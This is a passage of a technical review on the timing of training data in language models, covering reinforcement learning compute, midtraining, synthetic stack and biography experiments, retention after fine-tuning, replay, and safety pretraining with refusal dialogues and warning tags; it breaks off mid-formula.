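where L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the compute spent on reinforcement learning. The function f gives the score at a reference amount of compute, C_ref, and g the gain from each tenfold increase. A lower pretraining loss predicted a higher score almost perfectly in rank order. More pretraining tokens also went with a larger g, so better-prepared models improved faster.

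Under the formula, a model that is d points behind needs 10^(d/g) times as much reinforcement learning compute to catch up, where g is the number of points gained from each tenfold increase. If g is 5, a model that is 10 points behind needs 100 times as much compute. The fit covers only the range before scores level off, so it can't show whether a weakly pretrained model would eventually reach the same maximum score.

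When the total compute budget was small, starting reinforcement learning early from a weak model was not worthwhile. As the budget grew, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. Beyond a certain point, then, late reinforcement learning helps more than further pretraining. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning also raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but it reinforced wrong moves too.

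Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, using checkpoints after 10 to 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Both experiments vary how much pretraining a model gets, so they measure how much a weak start harms it. Measuring the harm from bad timing would require moving a fixed set of reasoning data from early to late in training, which neither experiment does.

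### A small early share and a midtraining phase

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) provides the best evidence that later training can fill a gap in the pretraining data. Models with 100 million parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens of synthetic arithmetic problems. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. One setting was rare in pretraining and appeared only in problems with two operations. Half the problems in reinforcement learning then came from that setting, with up to 20 operations.

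If the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to teach it. With 1%, the models learned to solve even its hardest problems at least once in 128 attempts. This is consistent with how reinforcement learning works, since it can reinforce a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. The 1% that was enough here is much less than the 20% Akter and colleagues used, but the task was far simpler.

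Zhang and colleagues also tested a midtraining phase on problems close to those used in reinforcement learning. Pretraining had covered problems with two to ten operations. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, midtraining followed by reinforcement learning outperformed reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% with the same compute. Predicting worked solutions can teach a model to produce correct answers that rewards can then reinforce, so part of the preparation for reinforcement learning can come after pretraining.

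Larger midtraining experiments have given similar results. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes a phase in which a teacher model inserts short passages of reasoning into ordinary pretraining text. The student learns to write such passages, first by imitation and then through rewards from a judge model. The student reasoned better both before and after standard reinforcement learning. In *OctoThinker* (2025), Wang and colleagues found that midtraining on mathematics and long worked solutions improved later reinforcement learning. These results show that midtraining helps, but they do not show that it works as well as including the same data from the start, because neither comparison includes a model trained that way.

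*Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) comes closer. It uses logic puzzles to compare a separate midtraining phase with mixing the same kind of data into the last part of pretraining. The separate phase that gave the best accuracy before reinforcement learning did not give the best accuracy after it. A developer who compares ways of adding data late by their accuracy at the end of midtraining could therefore choose the wrong one.

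Adding more reasoning data also leaves less of a fixed training budget for individual facts. Huang, Zhang and colleagues studied this tradeoff in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), using an artificial world of 64 entities and eight relations. They trained a one-layer transformer on every fact individually, but included only some of the facts in chains of reasoning. A mix of single facts and chains worked better than either alone. When the chains were longer, the best mix had a larger share of single facts, because each chain used more of the budget. If the same holds in language models, a developer who fills the remaining tokens with long reasoning traces may leave too few for the facts those traces combine.

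## Synthetic data experiments that change only the order

Most tests of early reasoning data changed its amount or variety along with its timing. This is hard to avoid with natural text, because sources run out and ordinary web pages already contain some code and worked solutions. A program can generate as much artificial data as an experiment needs, so researchers can keep the content and amount fixed and change only when the data appears in training.

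### A stack task before, during and after language

*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2026) did this with data that simulate a stack, a memory in which the last item added is the first to come out. Each example lists operations that push a symbol onto the stack or pop the top one off, then gives the symbols that remain. After push A, push B, pop, push C, the stack holds A and C. To predict the answer, a model has to track the stack through the whole sequence. The symbols are arbitrary, so the task teaches no facts and no English. The task comes from *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), which trained language models briefly on abstract data before ordinary text.

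For the timing test, Shinnick and colleagues trained models with 135 million parameters on 2.69 billion tokens of educational web pages. The stack phase took 5,000 steps and added only about 1% to the tokens. They placed it before the language data, after 25%, 50% or 75% of that data, or at the end. They then fine-tuned each model on up to 20,000 questions from one of three benchmarks that require combining several facts: MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

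The stack phase had its own optimiser, with a separate warmup and decay. When it interrupted the language data, the language run and its learning-rate schedule paused, then resumed where they had stopped. A stack phase late in the run therefore didn't inherit a low learning rate, unlike late code in the experiments of Liu and colleagues.

Training on the stack task first brought the largest gain. Interrupting the language data with it brought smaller gains, and training on it afterwards brought none on average. Shinnick and colleagues tried three learning rates for the late phase, in case the original one was unsuitable. The table gives the peak learning rate for most of the model's parameters, and its last column gives the plain average of the three benchmarks.

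| Stack phase | Peak learning rate | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.10 | 41.34 | 50.37 | 43.27 |
| Before language | 0.004 | 41.99 | 43.54 | 51.24 | 45.59 |
| After language | 0.004 | 23.57 | 25.07 | 44.96 | 31.20 |
| After language | 0.0013 | 35.97 | 38.66 | 49.26 | 41.30 |
| After language | 0.0004 | 37.93 | 40.57 | 50.01 | 42.84 |

The learning rate that worked best when stack data came before language data did severe damage when the stack data came after. Lower rates did less damage, and the lowest left the model scoring just below what it would have scored without any stack data. This pattern is consistent with forgetting. The stack task uses tokens from the language model's vocabulary as meaningless symbols, so large training steps on it probably disturb what the model has learned about those tokens as words. No language data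 was mixed into the late phase to prevent this, so the test doesn't show what effect late stack data would have with replay.

The smaller gains in the middle of the run have a similar complication, because every stack phase had the same length but the amount of language training after it varied. After an interruption at 75%, a quarter of the language tokens remained, and the language learning rate had already fallen to about a quarter of its peak. Weighted by learning rate, that last quarter amounts to only about 7% of the language run. This left the model little opportunity to repair any damage or to build on what it had learned from the stack task. Each run contained one solid block of stack data, so these runs don't test a mixture weight, although Shinnick and colleagues describe them as mixing abstract data with language.

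### A reasoning test without English

A second test, an artificial task called DEPO, avoids the problem of forgotten English. The model receives ten links between symbols, which form a closed loop but are listed in random order. It then has to name the symbol one to four steps after a given starting point. Going four steps requires looking up four links in the right order.

Shinnick and colleagues trained four-layer networks with about 13 million parameters. Networks that trained on the stack task, then on language and finally on DEPO reached almost perfect accuracy at every distance. Networks without the stack phase still failed on some four-link questions at the end of training. When the stack phase came after language, final four-link accuracy was lower than without the stack phase. The result was the same whether the language data were simple children's stories or educational web pages.

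When a network trained on the stack task and then on DEPO, with no language phase, it learned DEPO quickly and reached nearly perfect accuracy. So training on the stack task immediately before DEPO can prepare a fresh network, but it fails to prepare one that has already learned language. This is better evidence for entrenched early features, or for some other loss of plasticity, than the question-answering scores are. It isn't conclusive, because the late stack phase may also have destroyed something useful for DEPO that the network had learned from language.

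Part of the early benefit may come from the size of the weights. To test this, Shinnick and colleagues trained networks on the stack task, then either shuffled the values within each weight matrix or replaced them with random values of the same mean and variance. On DEPO, both kinds of network learned slightly better than one with an ordinary random start, but much worse than networks with intact weights. Most of the benefit therefore depends on what the network learned from the stack task.

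### What the early phase improves, and for how long

Adding the stack task left the 135-million-parameter model's loss on held-out web pages about the same, and made the loss slightly higher in a 360-million-parameter model. The improvement appeared only after fine-tuning, and mainly on questions in which each step needs the answer to the previous one. There was no consistent gain on questions that compare or merge independent facts.

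Early data can also do harm. Shinnick and colleagues replaced the stack with a queue, which removes the oldest item first. The operations looked identical, and only the answers changed. For example, push A, push B, pop, push C now leaves B and C instead of A and C. The loss in language pretraining was again similar, but these models did worse on the question-answering benchmarks than models trained with no abstract data.

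The gain from the stack task persisted throughout the language run. Shinnick and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints from several points in pretraining, and the model with the early stack phase scored higher at every one than its counterpart trained on the same number of language tokens. But the run lasted only 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 800 or more for Liu and colleagues' models. Shinnick and colleagues cite two other studies as evidence of a wider effect: one on formal derivations that ran to about 400 tokens per parameter, and one by Jiang and colleagues with models of up to 1.3 billion parameters. Neither study compared early with late abstract data.

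Adding three more stack phases, 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the language data, raised the scores on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA above those from the initial phase alone but lowered the score on MuSiQue.

These results don't transfer directly to code or safety data. A developer who adds code late wants the model to write code, but stack data are useful only if they improve how the model learns something else, and coming first clearly helps with that. The model may still have learned the stack task itself well when the stack data came late.

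### Invented biographies

The position of data can also determine whether a model can use a fact it has memorised. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, generated short biographies of 100,000 invented people. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born on October 2, 1996, spent her early years in Princeton, studied communications at MIT, and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park. Her biography gives each of these six facts in its own sentence and names her only at the beginning.

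Allen-Zhu and Li trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies of all 100,000 people. They also taught the models to answer questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", but only about half of the people, and tested them on the other half. The models had trained many times on the biographies of the people in the test half, but never on questions about them. An answer counted only if it matched the correct one exactly.

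| Biographies in pretraining | When the questions came | Accuracy on untested people |
|---|---|---|
| One per person | In fine-tuning | 9.7% |
| One per person | Mixed into pretraining | 86.6% |
| One per person, its sentences shuffled five ways | In fine-tuning | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | In fine-tuning | 41% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | In fine-tuning | 96.6% |

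With one biography per person and the questions held back for fine-tuning, the model could recite Anya's biography but could not say where she was born. Most of its 9.7% accuracy came from birth dates, which always directly followed the name in the biographies. The model gave these correctly for a third of the people. A model with 682 million parameters that went through the biographies 1,350 times did no better. Longer fine-tuning would hardly have helped, since the models already answered almost every question about the people in the fine-tuning set.

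To find the cause, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on a single version of each biography, a classifier could predict the first token of the employer's name with only about 2% accuracy until just before the employer appeared. The model had stored the employer as the continuation of a particular sequence of words, and the name "Anya Briar Forger" alone was not enough to retrieve it. With five wordings in shuffled order, accuracy was almost 100% from the first point tested, before the biography had stated any of the facts. The varied texts shared little except the person and the facts, so the model linked each fact to the name.

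Moving the questions from fine-tuning into pretraining changed more than their order. In the mixed runs, questions made up 80% of the training entries, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that a higher share of questions gave better results. The models in these runs also learned in an unusual sequence, first learning facts about half of the people from the questions, then connecting these facts with the biographies, and only later becoming able to answer questions about everyone else. Still, the fine-tuned models learned the answers in their training set almost perfectly, so too little practice on those questions doesn't explain why they failed on the others.

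The experiments on paraphrases compare pretraining with and without them. Allen-Zhu and Li advise developers to rewrite important texts before pretraining because fine-tuning is often too late, but the fine-tuning that failed in their experiments used a set of questions. These results don't show what would happen if a developer continued pretraining on five new versions of Anya's biography, which would give the model another chance to link the facts to her name.

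Not every fact may need early paraphrases. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the pretraining data, then fine-tuned the model on questions about only the celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding ordinary books and encyclopedia text instead did not help in this way. A model can apparently learn from texts about one group of people how to store facts about another, provided the texts about both groups have a similar form.

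### Mistakes followed by corrections

Researchers have compared adding one kind of artificial data during pretraining with adding it in a full-scale late phase. In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.2, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated school-level mathematics problems in which each quantity depends on others, so a solution must compute them in a workable order. The most common mistake is to start on a quantity before the ones it depends on are known. In the error-correction data, some solution steps begin with such a mistake, followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step.

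Models pretrained on these data solved more problems than models pretrained on the same number of tokens of flawless solutions. On one set of problems harder than any in training, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when the probability of inserting a mistake at each step was 50%. The models rarely reproduced the inserted mistakes, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation.

Ye and colleagues then took models pretrained on error-free solutions and trained them further on the error-correction data. The next table shows average accuracy across all their test sets for a mistake rate of 20%.

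| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Flawless solutions only | 91.8% |
| Error-correction data from the start | 96.2% |
| Flawless solutions, then LoRA on error-correction data | 85.2–92.9% |
| Flawless solutions, then full fine-tuning on error-correction data | 96.9% |

LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to some of them. Here it changed only the embeddings, which turn tokens into numbers, and two matrices in each attention layer. The range covers additions of different sizes, with and without a setting that kept the models from learning to predict the mistakes. The late phase used at least half as many tokens as pretraining, and accuracy had stopped improving by the end. Yet the best version recovered only a quarter of the benefit of early error-correction data.

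Full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, recovered all of it. This is compensation through extra tokens and a rewarmed learning rate. The late phase used as many tokens as pretraining, doubling the length of the training run, and began a new decay from half the original peak rate. When Ye and colleagues also doubled the run of a model that had error-correction data from the start, the late model had no significant advantage over it.

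They conclude that error-correction data belong in pretraining. This is reasonable advice for saving compute, since a developer who starts with such data gets nearly the same accuracy with half the training, but the result doesn't support a critical period. Updating a restricted set of weights with LoRA was not enough, but full fine-tuning worked, so the late start had done no permanent harm. The test was also easy for late data because every late example still contained a complete correct solution, so there was little to make the model forget its earlier training.

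Detecting a mistake required far less late training. Models that had seen only flawless solutions could classify with about 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, after training that changed very few of their weights. Using this signal to make a model retry a faulty step raised accuracy on one difficult problem set from 78% to only about 80%, while models given error-correction data early in training reached 95%. How much late training a skill needs therefore depends on how much of it the model already has.

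### New facts in models pretrained on natural text

A model pretrained on varied natural text can do more with a fact that arrives late than the biography models could, since they had learned almost nothing except biographies. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, give the example of a model fine-tuned on the statement that John Doe lives in Tokyo. Asked what language the people in John Doe's city speak, it answers Japanese. The model learned where John Doe lives only in fine-tuning, but it had already learned in pretraining how to connect a person with a city and a city with its language. Feng and colleagues attribute the result to internal structures that form in pretraining and let a model use facts it stores later. This fits the celebrity experiment, in which the model learned from one group how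 to store facts and applied that to another group.

Evidence from larger models also suggests that how a model stores a fact affects its later use. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) covers eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and 70 kinds of facts. Facts that a simple linear classifier could read from a model's internal state before fine-tuning supported more generalization afterwards. This readability predicted generalization better than whether the model could recall the fact, and it remained predictive after controlling for recall and for how often the subject occurs in text. The result agrees with what Allen-Zhu and Li found in their small models. However, it is a correlation in finished models, and does not show whether the same facts would have become readable if they had entered pretraining earlier or later.

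## Early exposure to fine-tuning data and what survives further fine-tuning

Most of the experiments on late code, mathematics and reasoning data tested models soon after the last training phase, so they give little evidence about retention. Lawrence Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, added another round of training on unrelated data and then measured again. (They are not the Feng and colleagues who studied facts learned in fine-tuning.)

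### Three stages and two measurements

In these experiments, a developer pretrains a model on C4, the web text that Liu and colleagues also used. The developer then post-trains it on a much smaller corpus to add an ability, either knowledge of music (from MusicPile) or instruction following (from FLAN). Finally, a user fine-tunes the model on a third dataset, which contains chemistry texts, instructions or music.

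Feng and colleagues define two losses on held-out examples of the post-training data, D_post:

immediate loss = L(θ_post; D_post)

retained loss = L(θ_ft; D_post)

Here θ_post are the parameters when the developer finishes, and θ_ft are the parameters after the user's fine-tuning. Both losses use the same examples, so the difference shows how much earlier learning the fine-tuning destroyed. The experiments also track the loss on the user's data, since a model could keep its knowledge of music simply by learning no chemistry.

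Early exposure means that the model also sees some of the post-training corpus during pretraining, scattered among the web pages. λ is the fraction of that corpus the model sees, from 0 for none to 1 for one full pass, rather than the corpus's weight in the pretraining mixture. The main model has 135 million parameters and pretrains on about 10 billion tokens, so one full pass through 300 million tokens of music gives music a mixture weight of about 3%, while a full pass through a corpus of 30 million tokens gives it a weight of 0.3%.

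### Post-training until the loss stops falling

Feng and colleagues tested whether late training could make up for missing early exposure. They raised λ in steps of a quarter, then post-trained every model on music until its held-out loss stopped improving. The post-training limit of 2 billion tokens allowed nearly seven passes through the largest music corpus and more than 60 through the smallest. They then fine-tuned all the models on chemistry at the same learning rate.

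For all three sizes of music corpus, early exposure hardly changed the immediate loss, but the retained loss fell consistently as λ rose. A developer who compared the models before release would have seen no reason to include music in pretraining.

The paper plots these losses but doesn't list the values. *Learning to Remember* (Feng, 2026), an undergraduate thesis that contains the same experiments, plots them on a scale from about 1.4 to 2.2. A loss 0.1 lower corresponds to about 10% more probability for the correct token.

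Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in a broader comparison, where the user's data were instructions instead of chemistry. They paired models that differed only in whether they had seen music in pretraining. Most pairs had similar immediate losses, but the model with early exposure often had a much lower retained loss.

The test doesn't isolate timing, because a model with λ = 1 has trained on the music corpus one extra time, during pretraining. It does show that models can differ in retention even when their loss right after fine-tuning doesn't reflect it.

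### One pass through the music

Feng and colleagues gave every model exactly one pass through the music data, so that they could separate the effect of timing from the effect of amount. A fraction λ of the data came in pretraining and the rest in post-training. At λ = 0, all of it came in post-training, at a weight of 100%. At λ = 1, all of it was spread through pretraining, and the model was deployed without post-training.

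With the same number of music tokens, moving music into pretraining raised the immediate loss, measured before the chemistry fine-tuning, and lowered the retained loss, measured after it. This again held for all three corpus sizes. Starting on music late therefore needed no compensation on the immediate loss. The thesis plots these losses between about 1.6 and 2.4.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the best allocation lies between the two extremes, which is reasonable for a developer who cares about both losses. The evidence is less clear for retention alone, because they also report that the retained loss fell consistently as λ rose. That would put the best retention at or near λ = 1, where all the music is in pretraining.

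The training schedule may have made training on music late look worse with the smallest corpus. In the paper's wider sweeps of the 135-million-parameter model, post-training began with 500 warmup steps. If the one-pass runs did the same and used 1,024-token sequences like the larger model, 30 million tokens would have lasted at most about 150 steps, so post-training would have ended before the learning rate reached a third of its planned peak. With 300 million tokens and the same batch size, warmup would have taken only a third of post-training.

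The music in pretraining was also mixed with web text, whereas post-training used only music, so the better retention could come from the mixing and not from the early start. Adding the 300 million tokens to the last tenth of pretraining, at a weight of about 30%, would help separate the two explanations, but Feng and colleagues did not train a model this way.

### Other data and larger models

A single fine-tuning learning rate might suit one model better than another, so Feng and colleagues repeated the comparison over many settings for both post-training and fine-tuning. For each method, they drew a frontier of the models that no other model from that method beats on both of two losses. In all four combinations of datasets, early exposure improved the frontier of the 135-million-parameter model. At the same loss on the user's data, models with early exposure had a lower retained loss.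 They also kept more of their ability to predict web text. Early exposure also helped when post-training used LoRA.

They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens. Early exposure to music again improved retention. Early exposure to FLAN did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining instruction-following and learning chemistry, though it still helped preserve web text. The thesis had described this FLAN result as an improvement. Early exposure to Tulu 3, a newer instruction collection that includes conversation, code and safety examples, helped the larger model retain what it had learned when the user's data were music. The evidence at this size is less consistent for instruction-following than for knowledge of music. This inconsistency matters for safety behaviour after benign fine-tuning.

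In the 1-billion-parameter model, the ranking of the methods appeared within the first 6% of the user's fine-tuning and stayed the same to the end, so the amount of fine-tuning did not determine it.

Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo 2, a public model with 7 billion parameters. They could not change its pretraining, so they used the base model's loss on each instruction example to estimate how familiar the example already was. They then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned version on 52 million tokens of chemistry and tested it on 50,000 of the examples. Performance fell less on the familiar ones. Among examples on which the instruction-tuned model had the same loss, it fell only about a quarter as much on familiar examples as on unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, and familiar examples may also use more common language that chemistry texts help to preserve.

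### Features that later training leaves alone

The paper's explanation uses a two-layer linear network, a relative of the networks that Kleinman and colleagues studied. The network learns three tasks in turn, which stand for web text, music and chemistry. The correct answers for task t come from a matrix

A_t = U Σ_t Vᵀ

where the numbers on the diagonal of Σ_t give the strength of each feature in that task. U and V are the same for all three tasks. The features fall into three groups:

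- Invariant features have the same strength in every task.
- Inconsistent features matter in every task, but music needs them at a greater strength, σ_post, than web text, σ_pre, or chemistry.
- Specialised features have strength β in music, and the inputs from web text and chemistry do not vary along them at all.

In such a network, a feature grows in proportion to its current strength, so a feature that starts at zero stays at zero. Pretraining on web text alone leaves the specialised features at zero. Post-training can then lower the loss on music only by changing the inconsistent features, and later fine-tuning on chemistry changes them back. If a share α of the pretraining data is music, the specialised features reach a strength of αβ. Fine-tuning on chemistry gives these features no gradient, so it doesn't erase the information about music that they store.

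This picture explains why a small amount of early music might be enough. If β is large, even a small α lets the specialised features grow. But the formal proof has a problem. It assumes that early exposure makes the specialised features stronger than the inconsistent ones:

αβ > (1 − α) σ_pre + α σ_post

This can hold only if β is greater than σ_post. Elsewhere, the proof assumes that β is less than half the difference between σ_post and σ_pre. These conditions can't both be true, since the strengths are never negative.

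Without the limit on β, the argument works, but it also predicts that early exposure lowers the immediate loss. The network with early exposure never learns the inconsistent features, which leaves an error of σ_post² for each one, while the other network never learns the specialised features, which leaves the larger error β². However, early exposure made almost no difference to the immediate loss in the language models that were post-trained until the loss stopped falling.

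The theory's assumptions also rule out late repair. A real network probably begins post-training with weak traces of many features rather than exact zeros, and longer post-training might strengthen those traces. The linear network therefore shows how early data could be protected, but not that late data must remain fragile.

### An immediate gain from repeated data

*The Finetuner's Fallacy*, by Baek and colleagues at the data company DatologyAI, reports that early exposure also improves the loss measured right after fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of mostly general text. The specialised corpora were music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, with 300 million tokens each. For some models, they mixed one of these corpora into the data throughout pretraining, at a weight of 0.1% to 5%. They then fine-tuned all models on the corpus until the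 held-out loss stopped falling, and searched for the best learning rate in each case.

After this fine-tuning, the models with early exposure had 2.0% lower loss than the standard models on music, 1.5% lower on proofs and 0.8% lower on chemistry. A model that saw music early needed about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match the standard model at 200 billion. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model without it. On chemistry, early exposure closed only 23% of the gap between the two sizes.

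The fallacy in the title is the belief that fine-tuning a large general model is the cheapest way to get a specialised model. Pretraining a smaller model with the specialised data costs more at first, but that model is cheaper to run. Baek and colleagues estimate that the smaller model becomes cheaper overall once it has read or generated roughly 1 trillion tokens in use.

They attribute most of the benefit to reduced overfitting. A model that fine-tunes on only 300 million tokens starts to memorise them, and its held-out loss rises after about five passes. In pretraining, general text surrounds the specialised examples and limits memorisation. A model pretrained with music at a weight of 5% went through it about 33 times, yet overfitted less in fine-tuning than a model seeing the music for the first time. A developer who starts late can't close this gap with more passes, because they make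 the held-out loss worse. In this case, the shortage of distinct data limits late training, even if the model has lost no plasticity.

Early repetition can go too far as well. Baek and colleagues describe the held-out loss after T tokens of pretraining as

L(T) = A·Tᵇ + C + G·Tᵍ

where b is negative and g lies between 0 and 1. The first two terms give the loss on the repeated training text, which keeps falling. The last term is the growing gap between that loss and the held-out loss. The coefficients depend on the mixture weight. With 10% music, the held-out loss began to rise after roughly 50 to 70 billion tokens, while smaller weights continued to help for much longer.

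### Why the two papers disagree about the immediate loss

Both papers use up to 300 million tokens of music and allow repeats in the later phase. In pretraining, however, Feng and colleagues showed their models the music at most once, while Baek and colleagues repeated it about 13 times at a weight of 2% and 33 times at 5%. This greater early exposure probably explains part of the larger immediate benefit that Baek and colleagues found.

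The later phases also differed in learning rate. Feng and colleagues tried peak rates from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻³ when post-training their small model, while Baek and colleagues went no higher than 10⁻⁴, a quarter of the peak in pretraining. Both groups used larger steps on late data than Akter and colleagues did in SFT, and a stronger late phase may remove more of the initial difference.

The disagreement may also be smaller than it sounds. A 2% reduction from a loss of 1.5 is 0.03, which would be hard to see on the scale of Feng's graphs. The results are compatible if early exposure brings a small immediate gain and a larger gain in retention.

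Baek and colleagues also found that the benefit of early exposure depends on how much related text pretraining already contains. In a translation experiment, when they reduced the share of Japanese in the general text from 10% to 0.1%, the gain from seeing translated sentences early rose from about 2% to 5%. A developer loses less by adding data late if the model has already learned part of the subject from the general corpus.

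The gain on music also grew with model size, across models from 300 million to 3 billion parameters. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* suggested the opposite trend for models that start on unsuitable data. The results may differ because the two papers study different problems. A larger model has more capacity to recover from unsuitable early data, but it can also memorise a small fine-tuning corpus more easily.

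### A late start with ten times the weight

Baek and colleagues found a case in which mixing in a small corpus late works better. They took a standard model after 180 billion tokens and trained it on another 20 billion, of which 1% came from a music corpus of only 30 million tokens. After fine-tuning on music, this model had a lower loss than models that had seen the same corpus from the beginning.

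One of the early mixtures gave music a weight of 0.1% over all 200 billion tokens, which amounts to 200 million tokens of music, or nearly seven passes through the corpus. The late mixture gave music ten times that weight over a tenth of the run, so it also supplied 200 million tokens. The learning rate was nearly the same in both cases because Baek and colleagues used a cosine schedule designed for 2 trillion tokens and stopped after 200 billion, when the rate was still about 98% of its peak. The late mixture did better even though the two matched in token count and almost matched in exposure weighted by learning rate.

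This is direct evidence that a higher weight can compensate for a late start when the learning rate stays high. It covers only a weight of 1%, far below the heavy code mixtures of Liu and colleagues. Baek and colleagues measured the loss right after fine-tuning on music and did not then fine-tune these models on a third subject, where the early music might have lasted better. With 3 million tokens of music, the late mixture repeated the corpus about 67 times, and the model overfitted badly. With 300 million tokens, the gains from mixing in music from the beginning kept growing with longer pretraining.

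### Whether longer pretraining makes a model harder to adapt

The late music data was added after 180 tokens per parameter. Many small models now train for much longer, and their parameters may respond differently to new data by the end. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Extending pretraining from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, about 30% more, made the model do more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks after the same kind of instruction tuning.

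Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. From controlled experiments and a theoretical analysis, they conclude that parameters become more sensitive to change as pretraining continues, so the same modification does more damage to what the model has already learned. An overtrained model still responds to new data, so it has not lost plasticity in the usual sense.

Sensitivity might help explain why heavy code mixes did harm late in Liu and colleagues' runs, although their experiments did not test this. It would also mean that developers need to be more careful when raising the learning rate for late data after a very long run.

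The number of tokens may not be the only cause of the damage, because in a run with a decaying learning rate, a later checkpoint has also trained at a lower rate. Yano and colleagues found that decay can itself lead to worse results after SFT. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) studies this link between learning rates and overtraining. If the schedule causes much of the damage, a developer could avoid that part by changing the schedule, without shortening the run.

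Springer and colleagues varied how long the model pretrained, not when it first saw a particular kind of data. Their main comparison is therefore a reason to add missing data before pretraining becomes very long, but it doesn't show that a model trained on that data from the start would avoid the same problem.

### Replay and dropout as late repairs

A developer who can't repeat pretraining can still change how the model learns the late data, for example with replay. If old text makes up a share p of the later phase, training minimises

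(1 − p) · L_new + p · L_old

so the old loss acts as a penalty on forgetting. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, present replay in this way and note that it also addresses overfitting on a small fine-tuning set.

Replay can even improve performance on the new task. According to Baek and colleagues, Kotha and Liang found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replaying general text in midtraining made the target data up to 2.06 times as efficient, so at best a model needed about half as much of it for the same result. The benefit was larger when pretraining had contained less of the target data, as is the case when a developer discovers a gap late.

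Baek and colleagues found that replay, which mixes general text into the fine-tuning data, did not replace early exposure. They fine-tuned models on music with 0%, 10% or 20% general text and chose the learning rate separately for each share. Replay slowed overfitting, and a 10% share helped the model that had seen no music in pretraining, but that model's loss on held-out music was still well above that of the model with early music and no replay.

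Feng and colleagues used replay earlier, in the developer's post-training phase, and measured its effect after the user's fine-tuning. They also tested dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's internal signals at each training step to discourage it from relying on a few signals that later training could easily disrupt. In the 135-million-parameter model, both methods improved retention, with or without early exposure. According to the thesis, each method alone was less effective than early exposure.

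In the 1-billion-parameter model, the methods differed more. Replay helped preserve web text but had little effect on the retention of music, whether web text made up 1% or 10% of the post-training budget. The small effect on music is also some evidence against the idea that mixing alone explains the benefit of early exposure, although a phase with 10% web text is still very different from pretraining. Dropout clearly improved the retention of music without any early exposure, but it raised the loss on web text in many runs, which Feng and colleagues attribute to insufficient tuning of the dropout rates. Combining early exposure, dropout and replay gave the best balance between retaining music and performing well on the user's task.

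## Safety data introduced at different points of pretraining

Models learn to refuse harmful requests, and fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken this behaviour. If early exposure protects refusals as it protected knowledge of music in Feng and colleagues' experiments, developers should add safety data from the start of pretraining. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* by varying when safety data entered a run of 600 billion tokens. The earliest start was usually best with a decoding method that relies on warning tags in the training data. With ordinary decoding, models usually did better when the safety data entered 20% to 60% of the way through.

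### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, developed the interventions that Sam and colleagues used. They first rated web pages for harm on a scale from 0 to 5. Two kinds of classifier rated each page and the higher rating counted, so that fewer harmful pages would slip through. They then treated the harmful text in several ways:

- They rewrote moderately harmful pages, with ratings of 1 to 3, to add context. A language model turned each page into something like a classroom lecture or a podcast, which kept the facts and explained the harm. One original page was an image gallery with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. In the new version, a parent explains to a child what happened and how racism led to it. The rewritten pages come to more than 100 billion tokens.
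- They turned the most harmful pages, with ratings of 4 and 5, into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses, explains why and sometimes suggests an alternative. They also turned these dialogues into articles about the ethics of the subject, which they call moral education.
- They inserted a warning tag into unsafe text. The tag is a special token placed at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length, and it never appears in safe text.

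A model trained on tagged text learns to expect the tag when a text is becoming harmful. Maini and colleagues use this in Safe Beam Search, or SafeBeam, a method of decoding (turning a model's predicted probabilities into text). Ordinary beam search develops several partial answers at once and keeps the most probable ones. SafeBeam adds a check at each step. For every partial answer y and every candidate token t that might follow it, SafeBeam computes two numbers:

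score = log p(y) + log p(t | y)

risk = p(tag | y, t)

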